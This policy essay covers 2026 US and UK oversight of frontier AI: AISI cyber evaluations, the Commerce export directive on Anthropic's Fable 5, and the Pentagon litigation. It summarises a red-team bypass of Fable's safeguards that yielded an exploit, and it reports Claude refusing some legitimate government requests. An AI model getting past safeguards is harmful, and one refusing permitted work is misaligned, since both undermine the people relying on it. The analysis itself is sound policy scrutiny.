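Fall left in July after about three months. Khanna's letter states in one place that he "resigned" and in another that the White House ousted him, while the Associated Press reported that he resigned. Arvind Raman, who runs NIST, became acting director and still held both jobs in November. If the White House did force Fall out, two removals in four months would begin to look like an attempt to disable CAISI. But a resignation followed by a slow search for a successor could equally be the result of neglect.

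### A framework that few people may read

The administration reportedly finished the voluntary framework in early August and declined to publish it, according to the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) found that it was still secret in mid-October. Outsiders did not know which models it covered, who could read it, or whether it prevented developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

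A framework of this kind is mostly procedure, which is the part of a test least useful to an adversary. Trump's order required officials to design the framework, and Hickok complains that the public cannot obtain the criteria even through a freedom of information request, so keeping it unpublished did not obviously break a rule. Both Conner and the Center for American Progress regard the framework as licensing in practice. If they are right, officials have used a different power, in the form of a nominally voluntary arrangement, to bypass the public procedure that normally precedes a binding regulation.

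On 3 August the five senators asked six officials to explain within 30 days how the government decides that a model is too risky, under which laws it acts, and how a company can appeal. They wanted an unclassified answer, with a classified annex if necessary. They also asked how officials record the changes to models that they informally ask developers to make, and how those records comply with the laws on public information and federal records. An official who deliberately kept no record of such a request might break a rule, but the senators did not allege that anyone had done this. Ten days later Khanna asked Lutnick to justify the changes of director, the removal of the announcement and the halt to publication.

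In October, the White House planned to transfer three senior CAISI officials, a move it blamed on poor coordination. It did not give that explanation for the informal reporting that two unnamed former officials described to the Associated Press in November. It did not answer specific questions about CAISI and instead pointed to its new Super Intelligence Force. Critics fear that officials will soften findings to please the technology industry, though the former officials described no such case.

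The new reporting line does not reduce CAISI's legal independence, because CAISI had none. But there is no written order that Congress or a court could examine. If White House staff used the reporting line to suppress an unwelcome result, it would become a way to disable an overseer, and the lack of a written order would make that hard to prove.

Cairncross himself lost his job after the November elections. Hindustan Times' account of his replacement quotes a person familiar with the change as saying that he lacked the credentials for the post. The account does not mention CAISI. His successor, Kirsten Davies, was the Pentagon's chief information officer.

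### What the British institute published

AISI tests the same companies' models and has an explicit security mission, but it publishes many of its results. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, and AISI published *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* that month. The model succeeded 73 per cent of the time on expert-level hacking exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025.

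These exercises test one skill at a time. Real attackers have to combine many, so AISI also built a simulated company network called The Last Ones. The model starts with access to the network and has to reach sensitive data in a protected database. The route has 32 steps, which *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) groups into nine milestones, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete it. Counting completed steps is more informative than recording success or failure, because testers can see progress long before any model finishes.

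| Model | When published | Complete attacks in 10 attempts | Average steps out of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | April | 0 | 16 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version | April | 3 | 22 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | May | 6 | Not stated in the text |
| GPT-5.5 | May | 3 | Not stated in the text |
| Kimi K3 | July | 1 | 17 |

The first version of Mythos Preview failed on a second network, Cooling Tower, which imitates industrial equipment. The newer version completed it in 3 of 10 attempts. In July the leading American models, again unnamed, averaged 28.5 steps on The Last Ones.

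AISI publicly described the weaknesses of these tests. The simulated networks have no defenders and few defensive tools, and models are not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access, but did not conclude that it could beat a well-defended one. In May it added that its set of shorter exercises contained only six tasks that would take an expert eight hours or more, and that Mythos Preview solved all six every time. The exercises had become too easy to measure the best models.

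The posts contain success rates, step counts and spending limits. They leave out the commands the models ran, the instructions the testers gave them and the specific flaws they exploited. AISI also held some results back for a time. In February it estimated internally that the length of hacking tasks models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months, down from 8 months in its estimate the previous November, but it didn't publish the February figure until May. In a July post on open-weight models, AISI cited internal testing from 2025.

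British organisations could act on what AISI did release. Alongside the April results, AISI told them to install security updates promptly, control access to their systems and keep thorough logs. No known attack drew on the posts, although attackers rarely reveal their sources. The most likely harm is indirect, in that a foreign government might decide to steal Mythos after seeing its scores. But Anthropic had already announced the model and was restricting access to it because of what it could do, so the scores gave a more precise measure of capabilities that every intelligence service already knew about.

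### Whether Britain's security agencies choose what is safe

Defenders of secrecy can object that AISI publishes only what Britain's security agencies allow. If so, its publications are no evidence about the results it withheld, which may be the ones that would do harm if published. AISI works closely with the National Cyber Security Centre, which is part of GCHQ. AISI calls the centre's staff colleagues and has written advice with them. It does not explain in the posts who had to approve them.

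This objection is partly right. AISI published success rates and step counts but not exploits or answer keys, so the absence of harm from its posts is evidence only about publishing the first two. AISI also built the networks it tests on, whereas a score on a real classified network could reveal how well that network is defended. The NSA would therefore have good reason to withhold the result of a trial like the one Anthropic and the intelligence agencies ran with Mythos.

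Yet if GCHQ's experts did screen the posts, their approval supports publication, because it would mean that people with access to secret intelligence judged it safe to release scores for the strongest American models by name. The NSA could make the same judgement about scores from simulated networks. To justify keeping its scores secret, it would have to show that they reveal more than the British ones, which the administration has not publicly tried to do.

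The British posts also depend on American permission. AISI can test an American model only if the developer shares it, and Conner's question about foreign governments is still open. If the secret framework discourages sharing, the public could lose its best source of government test results on American models, even if no official classifies a British report.

### Which parts to classify

The NSA has good reason to classify test items that draw on secret methods of attack or imitate secret systems. Answer keys that contain nothing secret still need protection to keep the test valid, but a civilian tester can restrict access to them without classifying them. Exploits should stay secret until the maker has repaired the flaw and had time to check the repair, and results from real classified networks should stay secret for longer.

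The evidence does not support similar secrecy for the procedure or for overall results from simulated networks. AISI has published both, with the models' names, without any known harm. CAISI did much the same for Chinese models after officials told it to stop. If an exact score could help a developer evade the threshold, the government can publish a range. It can also say whether it restricted a model because of a jailbreak, a flaw the company can repair, or a capability the government considers too dangerous, while keeping the technical proof secret.

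People who handle secrets routinely separate classified material from what can be published. In November the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) released a joint report on Chinese AI models with public findings and recommendations and a separate classified annex.

It remains least clear whether the threshold should be secret. No government has published one for hacking skills, so nobody has seen what an adversary or a developer would do with it. The NSA could reasonably keep the exact number secret for now, as long as someone outside the agency with a security clearance can check how it applies the number to each company.

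## Who may stop a model's release

A model that passes the NSA's threshold can still go on sale, because Section 3 of Executive Order 14409 gives nobody the power to stop it. But in June 2026 the Commerce Department, a civilian department, used export control law to take a model off the market on military intelligence grounds. The security agencies that used the model also lost access to it.

### The directive of 12 June

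Anthropic released two versions of the same model on 9 June. Fable 5 went on general sale with safeguards against use in cyber attacks. Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, went to a small group of partners for defensive work. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that American and British government testers had tried to break Fable's safeguards before the launch. Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) cites a person close to the company who claimed that the government had approved the release.

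Three days later, at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. He ordered the company not to give either model to foreign nationals anywhere in the world without a licence, and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to Bloomberg's account in *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (News Times, 2026). The ban covered foreigners living in the United States on temporary visas, including those who worked for Anthropic. The company had roughly ninety minutes to comply, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) by Spencer Fane, a law firm that represented one of Anthropic's customers.

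American citizens and permanent residents could still lawfully use both models, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check each user's nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argues that officials knew this would happen and wanted Americans to lose access to Fable too. It cites an unnamed official who told Axios that the model had to stay locked down, perhaps for a few weeks, until the government had strengthened its own national security systems. If so, officials wanted a delay and used export law because it was available.

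The NSA analysts who used Mythos on classified American networks also lost access to it, according to The Bulwark's opinion piece *American Intelligence Is in Crisis. Where's Congress?* Rozenshtein (2026) pointed out in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that the ban on foreign employees might also have kept out some of the researchers needed to fix the safeguards.

### Two accounts of the danger

In the letter, Lutnick cited a risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would get hold of the models, but he did not explain how. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said publicly that a partner trusted by both Anthropic and the government had shown a way around Fable's safeguards. He said the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and Anthropic had refused. The partner was Amazon, which invests in Anthropic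 and supplies it with computing power. According to the Atlantic Council, an unnamed White House official told Politico that the administration turned to export controls only "after begging them for hours to work with us".

Anthropic replied that the bypass was narrow and had exposed only minor flaws that other public models could find. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that Amazon's researchers had got Fable to identify several vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic then gave the exploit task to eight other models, including its small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese Kimi K2.7, and all of them produced the same demonstration.

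These are the company's own tests, but the cybersecurity experts who wrote to the government supported its position. The two sides may have agreed on what the researchers found and disagreed about what it implied. Anthropic judged the bypass by the little it had unlocked. An official could treat it as a sign that someone would soon find a general bypass that unlocked much more. Anthropic itself thought someone probably would eventually, but argued that it had made general bypasses hard to develop and would detect and shut down attacks that used them.

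Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), defended the decision before a House committee in July. "It wasn't based on a phone call," he said, but on an evaluation of the risks, according to S&P Global (2026). Asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he said this was CAISI's job. Yet Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. Both statements could be true, because strong safeguards can still have a gap. But the public has only Anthropic's word for CAISI's opinion, and CAISI could confirm or correct that account by publishing its opinion.

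The bypass also doesn't explain why the order covered Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards to bypass and was available only to chosen partners. *From PGP to Mythos* relays reports of a second cause: American officials suspected that a South Korean telecoms company with access to Mythos had ties to China. The company denied this. The second explanation would fit the ground Lutnick cited better than the bypass does, but no official has confirmed it.

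### How Anthropic got its models back

The department lifted the restrictions in two stages. On 26 June Lutnick let approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff use Mythos 5, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). He kept the right to change the list of approved organisations at any time. On 30 June he lifted the controls on both models, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 to users worldwide the next day. Mythos 5 returned only to the approved American organisations.

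Anthropic had meanwhile trained another filter, which it said blocked Amazon's technique more than 99 per cent of the time but also rejected more harmless programming requests. It had promised Lutnick to look for security risks, work with the government on standards for current and future releases, and report malicious activity. Lutnick could reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or if Anthropic broke those promises. Spencer Fane noted that the exact terms of the promises were undisclosed, and that the letter gave no criteria for reimposing controls and no right to notice, a hearing or an appeal.

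The government never announced the original order, which became public when Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June. By mid-July officials had not released the evaluation that Kessler mentioned, the list of approved organisations or the evidence of military intelligence risk. Four members of the House, two from each party, had asked for much of this by 26 June in *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). They also asked whether the department had measured any other developer's models against the same standard.

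### How export law reaches a chatbot

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department regulate the export of goods, technology and software. To use it against Anthropic, the department had to show that the models were something it could control, that giving people access to them counted as an export, that there was a risk of a kind named in the regulations, and that a private letter was enough.

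The models' weights are the easiest part to control. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model, so the weights resemble the blueprints and source code that export officials have long regulated. But customers never receive the weights, which stay on Anthropic's servers. Rozenshtein suggests that a model's answers might count as technology instead, because the regulations' definition includes information needed to develop or use controlled items, and an answer might explain how to build one. But Lutnick restricted the models as a whole and did not identify any dangerous kind of answer.

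An export normally involves sending something abroad, but the regulations also cover "deemed exports", in which a company releases controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States. This definition fits an Anthropic engineer from India who works directly with the weights quite well, but it doesn't fit a customer in Toronto who types a question and reads the reply. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS treated remote use of cloud software as outside its rules, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). In January 2026 the House passed a bill to bring remote access under the rules, which would have been unnecessary if the Commerce Department already had that power.

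Commerce could respond that using a model can amount to acquiring it. In distillation, a rival asks a model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic has complained of Chinese laboratories doing this. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this argument weak, because BIS does not treat sharing the machine-readable version of a program with a foreigner in the United States as a deemed export, even though a skilled engineer can partly reconstruct the source code from it.

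Lutnick relied on BIS's *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) to certain military-intelligence end uses*, which requires an "unacceptable risk" of military intelligence use in China, Russia, Venezuela and a few other countries, but he applied it to every foreigner in the world. The order left American accounts lawful, so a spy could still pose as an American. That weakens one possible defense of the order's breadth, which is that a spy can open an account from Canada as easily as from Beijing.

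BIS can require a licence through an "is informed" letter, which takes effect at once and needs no public consultation. It has sent such letters to Nvidia about chips for China, according to HSF Kramer's *License to Model* (2026). Lutnick also invoked a power in the 2018 Act to impose interim controls on emerging technologies, which an expert told Reuters the department had never used before. The Act allows interim controls by letter, but only for technologies that the government has already identified through an interagency process with public notice. The four House members asked whether the department had gone through that process. A month later, Kessler testified that "is informed" letters don't necessarily need the interagency review that licence applications get, but this doesn't settle whether the department had followed the process required for interim controls.

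The reading most favourable to the government is that a model with dangerous cyber skills is the sort of civilian technology with military uses that Congress wanted to control. On this reading, the cautious course is to stop access first and argue about the technical merits later, which Loveless (2026), in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, describes as the system working as designed. The opposite reading is that Commerce regulated a service under a law about transfers, and cited a danger from a handful of countries to restrict the whole world. The first reading is convincing for the weights and for employees who handle them. The second is more convincing for ordinary customers, who suffered nearly all the damage from the order.

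If the second reading is right, the department broke a rule. If the first is right, the order avoided a rule by using another power. Trump had disclaimed mandatory licensing in Section 3, but his Commerce Secretary obtained much the same result under a different law.

### Why no court decided

Legion LegalTech, which had built its product on Fable 5 and had employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, asking a federal judge to vacate the directive, according to The Next Web (2026). Its case was difficult because the 2018 Act exempts most decisions made under it from the Administrative Procedure Act, including that law's provisions on judicial review. A plaintiff can still argue that an order violates the Constitution or goes wholly beyond what Congress authorised, but judges apply a strict test to the second claim.

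Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* explains that Legion dropped the suit after access returned. Export cases often end this way. The D.C. Circuit (2007), the federal appeals court in Washington, dismissed a company's challenge to the State Department's policy of refusing it export licences because the department had abandoned the policy during the appeal. Courts sometimes hear a dispute that has ended if it was too short to litigate and is likely to recur. Lutnick's right to reimpose the controls would have helped Legion argue that this exception applied. For now, the Commerce Department can use the same letter again without a judge having ruled on it.

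The free speech argument comes from the 1990s, when the mathematician Daniel Bernstein needed a licence to publish an encryption program. Judge Marilyn Hall Patel held that the Commerce Department's encryption rules were an unconstitutional prior restraint, a ban on speech before it takes place. An appeals court panel agreed in 1999. The appeals court then withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, and the government relaxed the rules before the court ruled again. The EFF, a digital rights group that fought the rules, argues that restricting access to AI models raises the same concerns.

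Bernstein wanted to publish his own code, but Anthropic keeps its weights secret and sells a service. His case would be a closer precedent for a developer that wanted to publish its weights. The better argument for Fable is that customers who ask about a court case or a disease are seeking information, and the order cut off those answers along with the dangerous ones. A court would probably ask whether the government could have restricted only the dangerous answers, and Anthropic's new filter suggests that it could.

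### The limited preview of GPT-5.6

On 26 June, the day Lutnick eased the restrictions on Mythos, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had planned to open the model to everyone, but at the government's request the company first released it only to a small group of partners. Altman called this "bad news". OpenAI described it as a "short-term step" while it worked with the administration on a repeatable process for future releases. According to Axios, the company also said that the government's reviews of its model were not sustainable. On 8 July, according to the Center for American Progress, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch.

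Accounts differ on who chose the partners. OpenAI said it had told the government who was participating, while Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* described a list of government-approved partners. If officials could strike names off the list, OpenAI needed their permission for each customer, whereas it remained free to choose its customers if it only told officials who they were.

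Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) write in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* that the administration extended its restrictions to GPT-5.6. OpenAI says it received a request, not an export-control order, and was legally free to refuse. It still accepted a twelve-day delay, counting to the reported approval. The GPT-5.6 preview is therefore better evidence than the Fable shutdown about whether the voluntary framework was really voluntary, even though agencies had not yet finished designing the framework.

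### Whether the framework had become a licence

The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the administration created a licence requirement without a statute. Under a licence requirement, a company needs permission to do something and faces a penalty if it goes ahead without it.

The first is that officials ask developers to hold models back. OpenAI's announcement establishes this, and nobody in the administration seems to dispute it.

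Next, refusal has to carry a penalty. According to Sacks, Anthropic rejected a request to fix or withdraw Fable, and the export-control letter followed. The White House can argue that it was using an existing law to address a particular danger, not punishing Anthropic for declining to join the programme. Kessler undermined that argument in July with what a company's lawyer would reasonably take as a warning. Asked how the government could compel the next laboratory to come forward, he said companies now knew that BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the pathway in Trump's order.

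Lastly, officials must be able to decide when a model may be released and who gets it. They did so for Mythos through the list of approved organisations. The reported approval and the disputed partner list suggest that they also did so for GPT-5.6, but this evidence is weaker.

The administration's main defence is that Trump's order expressly creates no licensing requirement. The order's text supports this, but the claim is about how officials behave. A better defence is that a licensing requirement applies to everyone, whereas the government intervened in only two releases that summer. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, observed that officials imposed no similar controls on GPT-5.5, although the technique that worked on Fable reportedly worked on it too. Developers did not need permission to release most models, and the framework excluded open-weight models.

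The arrangement is more accurately described as a selective veto than as a licence. Most developers could release what they liked unless officials objected, but after Anthropic lost its main product in one evening, other companies had good reason not to defy an objection. A veto of this kind is in some ways worse for companies than a licence, which has an application form and a deadline. It also leaves more room for favouritism. The Center for American Progress imagines an administration secretly approving one political party's national committee as a trusted partner before an election and refusing the other party's. There is no evidence that this has happened, but the public would have no way of finding out.

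In August, the Center based its case on Fable, Mythos and GPT-5.6. Later releases are harder to use as evidence for either side, because the framework was still secret in mid-October. When a developer gives a new model to selected customers first, outsiders can't tell whether it did so out of caution, under the framework, or because an official called. Publicly, the White House turned to the companies' own controls. In December it met with the companies that had signed the voluntary accord to discuss auditors and internal safety teams. By the White House's account, the meeting produced no new condition for releasing a model. Kessler's threat still stood, though, and Lutnick still had the right to reimpose controls on Anthropic.

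### The case against any power over release

Critics of the June directive mostly want a better process, and Anthropic says the government should be able to block unsafe models under a fair and transparent law. A more radical view is that the NSA, CAISI and the Commerce Secretary should have no general power over releases. R Street and the EFF supply much of the argument for this view, although the EFF accepts that real cyber risks might justify limited rules.

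Its supporters can point out that civilian control did not protect Anthropic. Any official who can stop a release can also use that power to punish a company. The administration was already in a dispute with Anthropic over military uses of its models, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the directive as proof that the Pentagon had been right to exclude the company. A fairer law would reduce this danger but not remove it, since officials would still have to judge contested technical evidence about a company they might dislike.

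They can add that a ban often fails to keep a capability from attackers. Export controls work best on physical goods, which inspectors can count and trace. When people use a model through a website, there is no shipment to inspect, and R Street points out that an American user could forward the answers abroad. Z.ai released its open-weight model GLM-5.2 the day after the Fable shutdown. Graylin and Rosenwasser take this as proof that denying customers access drives them to rivals.

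Whether it also gives attackers a substitute is less certain. Kimi K2.7 could reproduce the small exploit at issue in June, but its successor, Kimi K3, fell far short of the leading American models in the joint British and American tests in July. Open-weight models could thus replace what Amazon's researchers had obtained from Fable, but not the full skills of a model like Mythos.

The third argument is that restrictions also hurt defenders. Companies and analysts who used Mythos to repair their networks lost access on the same evening as any foreign spies who were using it. Even without the power to stop a release, governments could prosecute hackers, let victims sue careless developers and help hospitals repair their systems. Companies could also restrict dangerous models themselves, as Anthropic did with Mythos in April without being ordered to.

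### A model that is in fact dangerous

Fable is an easy case for opponents of a power to block releases, because what Amazon's researchers obtained from it was available elsewhere. For a harder case, suppose, with invented numbers, that a start-up worth $20 billion has trained the only available model that can shut down hospital networks on request. Releasing it would earn the start-up $2 billion and benefit its customers by another $3 billion, but there is a 5 per cent chance that it would lead to attacks costing $200 billion.

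*expected harm = 0.05 × $200 billion = $10 billion*

The expected harm is twice the total benefit, so the model should not be released. But if the attacks happen, victims can recover at most the $20 billion that the company is worth. The company's expected loss is therefore at most 0.05 × $20 billion, or $1 billion, so release still looks profitable and the threat of lawsuits does not prevent it. Prosecuting the hackers later would not reopen the hospitals. A responsible developer would hold the model back, but this test concerns one that won't. The case against giving anyone the power to stop a release therefore fails in this example.

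Opponents can reply that officials will seldom know which models are dangerous. Suppose that 20 models in every 1,000 are as dangerous as this one, and that a test catches 18 of them but also wrongly flags 98 of the 980 harmless ones. Fewer than one in six of the 116 flagged models are then dangerous. If officials ban them all, and each would have brought the same $5 billion in benefits, they avoid a net loss of $90 billion on the dangerous models but give up $490 billion on the harmless ones. The ban does $400 billion more harm than good, even though the test classifies 90% of models correctly.

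A short delay gives a different result. If holding each model back for a few weeks costs $0.2 billion, the 116 delays cost about $23 billion. If hospitals and software makers use the time to repair the flaws, the delays prevent $180 billion in expected harm from the 18 dangerous models. These figures are not evidence about real models, but they illustrate why a power to delay is easier to defend than a power to forbid. That advantage depends on having flaws to repair. A few weeks' delay would do much less against a model that helps people make a toxin, so officials would need a far more accurate test for a restriction to do more good than harm.

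An emergency power to suspend a model after release might be enough if the model runs on the company's own servers, since Anthropic took Fable offline within hours. Officials would still have to notice the danger before the first serious attack. If the start-up published the model's weights instead, a suspension would come too late, and only a check before release could help. The administration's framework excludes open-weight models.

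## Who sets the limits on military and intelligence use

Anthropic and the Pentagon had been arguing for months over military use of the company's models before the export-control directive of June 2026 determined who could have them. The Pentagon, already a customer, wanted to use Claude, Anthropic's main model, for any lawful purpose, while Anthropic wanted to prohibit two uses. Both accepted that the armed forces must obey the law, but they disagreed about who may set limits beyond it.

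### Three claims to the decision

The argument for letting the executive set the limits rests on the chain of command. According to America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, decisions about the conduct of war must remain with officials who are accountable to the President and the public. The institute, which backed the government in court, adds that a vendor able to withhold or alter critical technology creates a risk even if it intends no sabotage. For example, a ship's crew might use an AI model to tell attacking drones from civilian aircraft. If the model refuses a task that its maker considers too close to autonomous warfare, sailors may die because of a judgement the company made months earlier.

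A supplier can reply that it knows better than the customer where its product fails. An aircraft maker, for example, can publish a maximum safe speed without claiming authority over the air force. Anthropic used this argument about weapons because it believed Claude could not yet conduct lethal autonomous warfare reliably. On surveillance, it argued that existing law did not address what a model can do with records an agency may lawfully hold. Those records may be scattered and cover millions of people, who used to be fairly safe because no agency had the staff to read everything, but a model can. A supplier is also free not to sell, and a government that dislikes its terms can buy elsewhere.

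Congress has the best formal claim to set these limits, because the Constitution gives it the power to make rules for the armed forces and to fund them. A statute applies no matter which company supplies the model, and the public can read it. Congress has limited wartime conduct before, as when the Detainee Treatment Act of 2005 restricted military interrogators to the techniques in the Army's field manual. President George W. Bush signed that law but reserved his powers as commander-in-chief, so even a clear statute may not settle the matter. Congress has not passed a ban on fully autonomous weapons.

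### What Anthropic could and could not control

A supplier can restrict its model by contract, by training it to refuse certain requests, or by keeping the ability to switch it off. Much of the litigation was about which of these controls Anthropic had.

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's Claude in 2024, and from March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a version for national security work. Anthropic's contract terms allowed analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these terms and could not see what the Pentagon asked Claude to do. The company would probably have to rely on outside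 sources, such as a contractor or a newspaper, to learn of a violation.

Training sets limits differently, because the model itself refuses requests. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic worked with the government to fix this. PJ Media's *Claude’s Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026) mentions other refusals in the appeals court's record that involved threat assessments, classified documents and intercepted messages describing violence. Anthropic built Claude Gov to handle more of this work.

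The Pentagon's most serious concern was that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a war. The government later abandoned this claim. Anthropic delivers a fixed model to the Pentagon's systems and cannot change it or shut it down afterwards. It can supply a new version, but the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each one before approving it.

Testing does leave some doubt. Say a new version wrongly refuses one in every 1,000 requests of a certain kind. Testers who try 500 such requests have a 61 per cent chance of seeing no refusal at all:

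*0.999⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.61*

A headquarters that then made 10,000 such requests would get about ten refusals, perhaps at a bad moment. These numbers are invented, but the problem is real, so the Pentagon's unease about trained limits is reasonable. Every supplier's models have the same problem. The government conceded in California that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other "black box" AI.

### From contract talks to the order of 27 February

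In autumn 2025 the Pentagon wanted to put Claude on a new platform, GenAI.mil, and told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept two, on surveillance and weapons. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, exchanged draft clauses from December until early March. In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every Pentagon contract for AI services. The same month, Amodei published an essay calling for firm limits on how democracies use AI, and the press began to cover the talks.

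Two episodes increased the Pentagon's distrust. According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders said at a December meeting that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for an exception to a red line. He took this as a demand for an "approval role" in military operations. If his account is accurate, no commander could be expected to like the arrangement, although offering to grant exceptions was also a concession. Later, an Anthropic executive questioned a software vendor about Claude's use in a military operation. Amodei assured the Pentagon that the company did not object to that use.

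On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would either declare it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct private industry, to make it supply Claude without restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile, because the first treats Claude as too dangerous for the government to keep using even though the second treats it as essential.

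Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for agencies such as the Pentagon. He accused the company of trying to "STRONG-ARM" the military. Just over an hour later, Hegseth told his department to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk and added that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Read literally, this barred military suppliers from using Claude even for work unrelated to their military contracts.

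Hegseth signed the formal designations on 3 March. The next morning Michael sent Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here".

### The two procurement laws

Hegseth relied on two laws with similar names for the danger and different definitions of it.

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Defence legislation drafted in 2010, after Congress became concerned about attacks through a global supply chain | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
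| Source of the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Conduct | Sabotage, malicious functions, or acts that "otherwise subvert" a system | Sabotage, malicious functions, data extraction, or acts that "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Main findings | Exclusion is necessary for national security, and less intrusive measures are not reasonably available | The same |
| Safeguards | Consultation, a risk assessment by the Pentagon's intelligence under secretary, and an explanation to Congress of the lesser measures considered | Notice to the supplier and a chance to respond, which the agency can postpone if national security is urgently at stake |

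Section 3252 lets the Pentagon keep a supplier out of its national security systems. It gives the Secretary no power over other agencies' purchases, or over a defence contractor's unrelated business. The government eventually conceded that no statute authorised Hegseth's wider ban on commercial activity, so that part of his order exceeded his legal authority.

Anthropic filed two lawsuits on 9 March because each law has its own route to court. It challenged the Section 4713 designation in the federal appeals court in Washington and everything else before a trial judge in San Francisco.

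### The California judgment

Judge Rita Lin blocked Trump's order, Hegseth's order and the Section 3252 designation on 26 March, while the case continued. She did not require the Pentagon to use Claude and left it free to change suppliers. On 27 August she decided the case mostly in Anthropic's favor, on three separate grounds.

The first was free speech. Anthropic had to show that its speech was protected, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial reason for the response. The government could still win by proving that it would have done the same without the speech. Lin relied heavily on the only analysis behind the designation, a four-page memo in which Michael wrote that the risk increased when Anthropic began acting "in an increasingly hostile manner through the press". She also noted that the same restrictions had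 been in place for two years, during which the Pentagon gave the company a top-secret clearance.

The government replied that it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused quietly. Lin found this unconvincing because government lawyers also argued that the company might secretly alter its model even after accepting the Pentagon's terms, in which case signing would not have protected it. Michael's own words are better evidence of motive than the timing, which Lin also emphasized. The punishment came a day after Amodei's public refusal, but also on the day of Hegseth's contract deadline, so the timing fits either motive.

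Lin's second ground was due process. Anthropic had no notice of the Pentagon's reasons and no chance to answer them before it lost the right to compete for federal work. Given that chance, the company could have corrected a technical mistake about remote access that Michael's memo depended on.

Third, she held that Hegseth had misused Section 3252. The law is about covert attacks, and a supplier that openly insists on contract terms is not an adversary planning sabotage. Hegseth had also told Congress that no lesser measure would work, but he had not discussed any. An obvious one was to stop buying Claude, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help with the transition.

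Anthropic lost its claim that Trump had violated the separation of powers. National Law Review's *National Security Is "Not a Blank Check"* (2026) reports that Lin issued a separate order on remedies that made her injunction permanent, cancelled the designation and refused the government even a short pause. The government had already appealed the March injunction, but both sides asked the western appeals court to wait for the ruling in Washington. In *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, Axios expected the August judgment to be appealed as well.

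A week after the judgment, Michael announced that Anthropic was "still a designated Supply Chain Risk" for the Pentagon and its contractors, as the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling* (2026) reported. His statement was accurate and consistent with the ruling, because Lin had cancelled the Section 3252 designation while the one under Section 4713 remained in force.

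### The Washington ruling

On 8 April, the appeals court in Washington declined to suspend Anthropic's designation as a supply-chain risk. The judges accepted that the company would probably suffer some irreparable harm, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026). They described this as a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" and gave more weight to the danger of judges managing the Pentagon's AI purchases during an active conflict. Their decision covered only the period before a ruling on whether the designation was lawful, and they agreed to hear the case quickly.

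At the hearing in May, Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao suggested that AI's unpredictability might itself justify the designation. "This is a fundamental black box," Rao said, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. On 25 September they ruled for the Pentagon over Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson's dissent.

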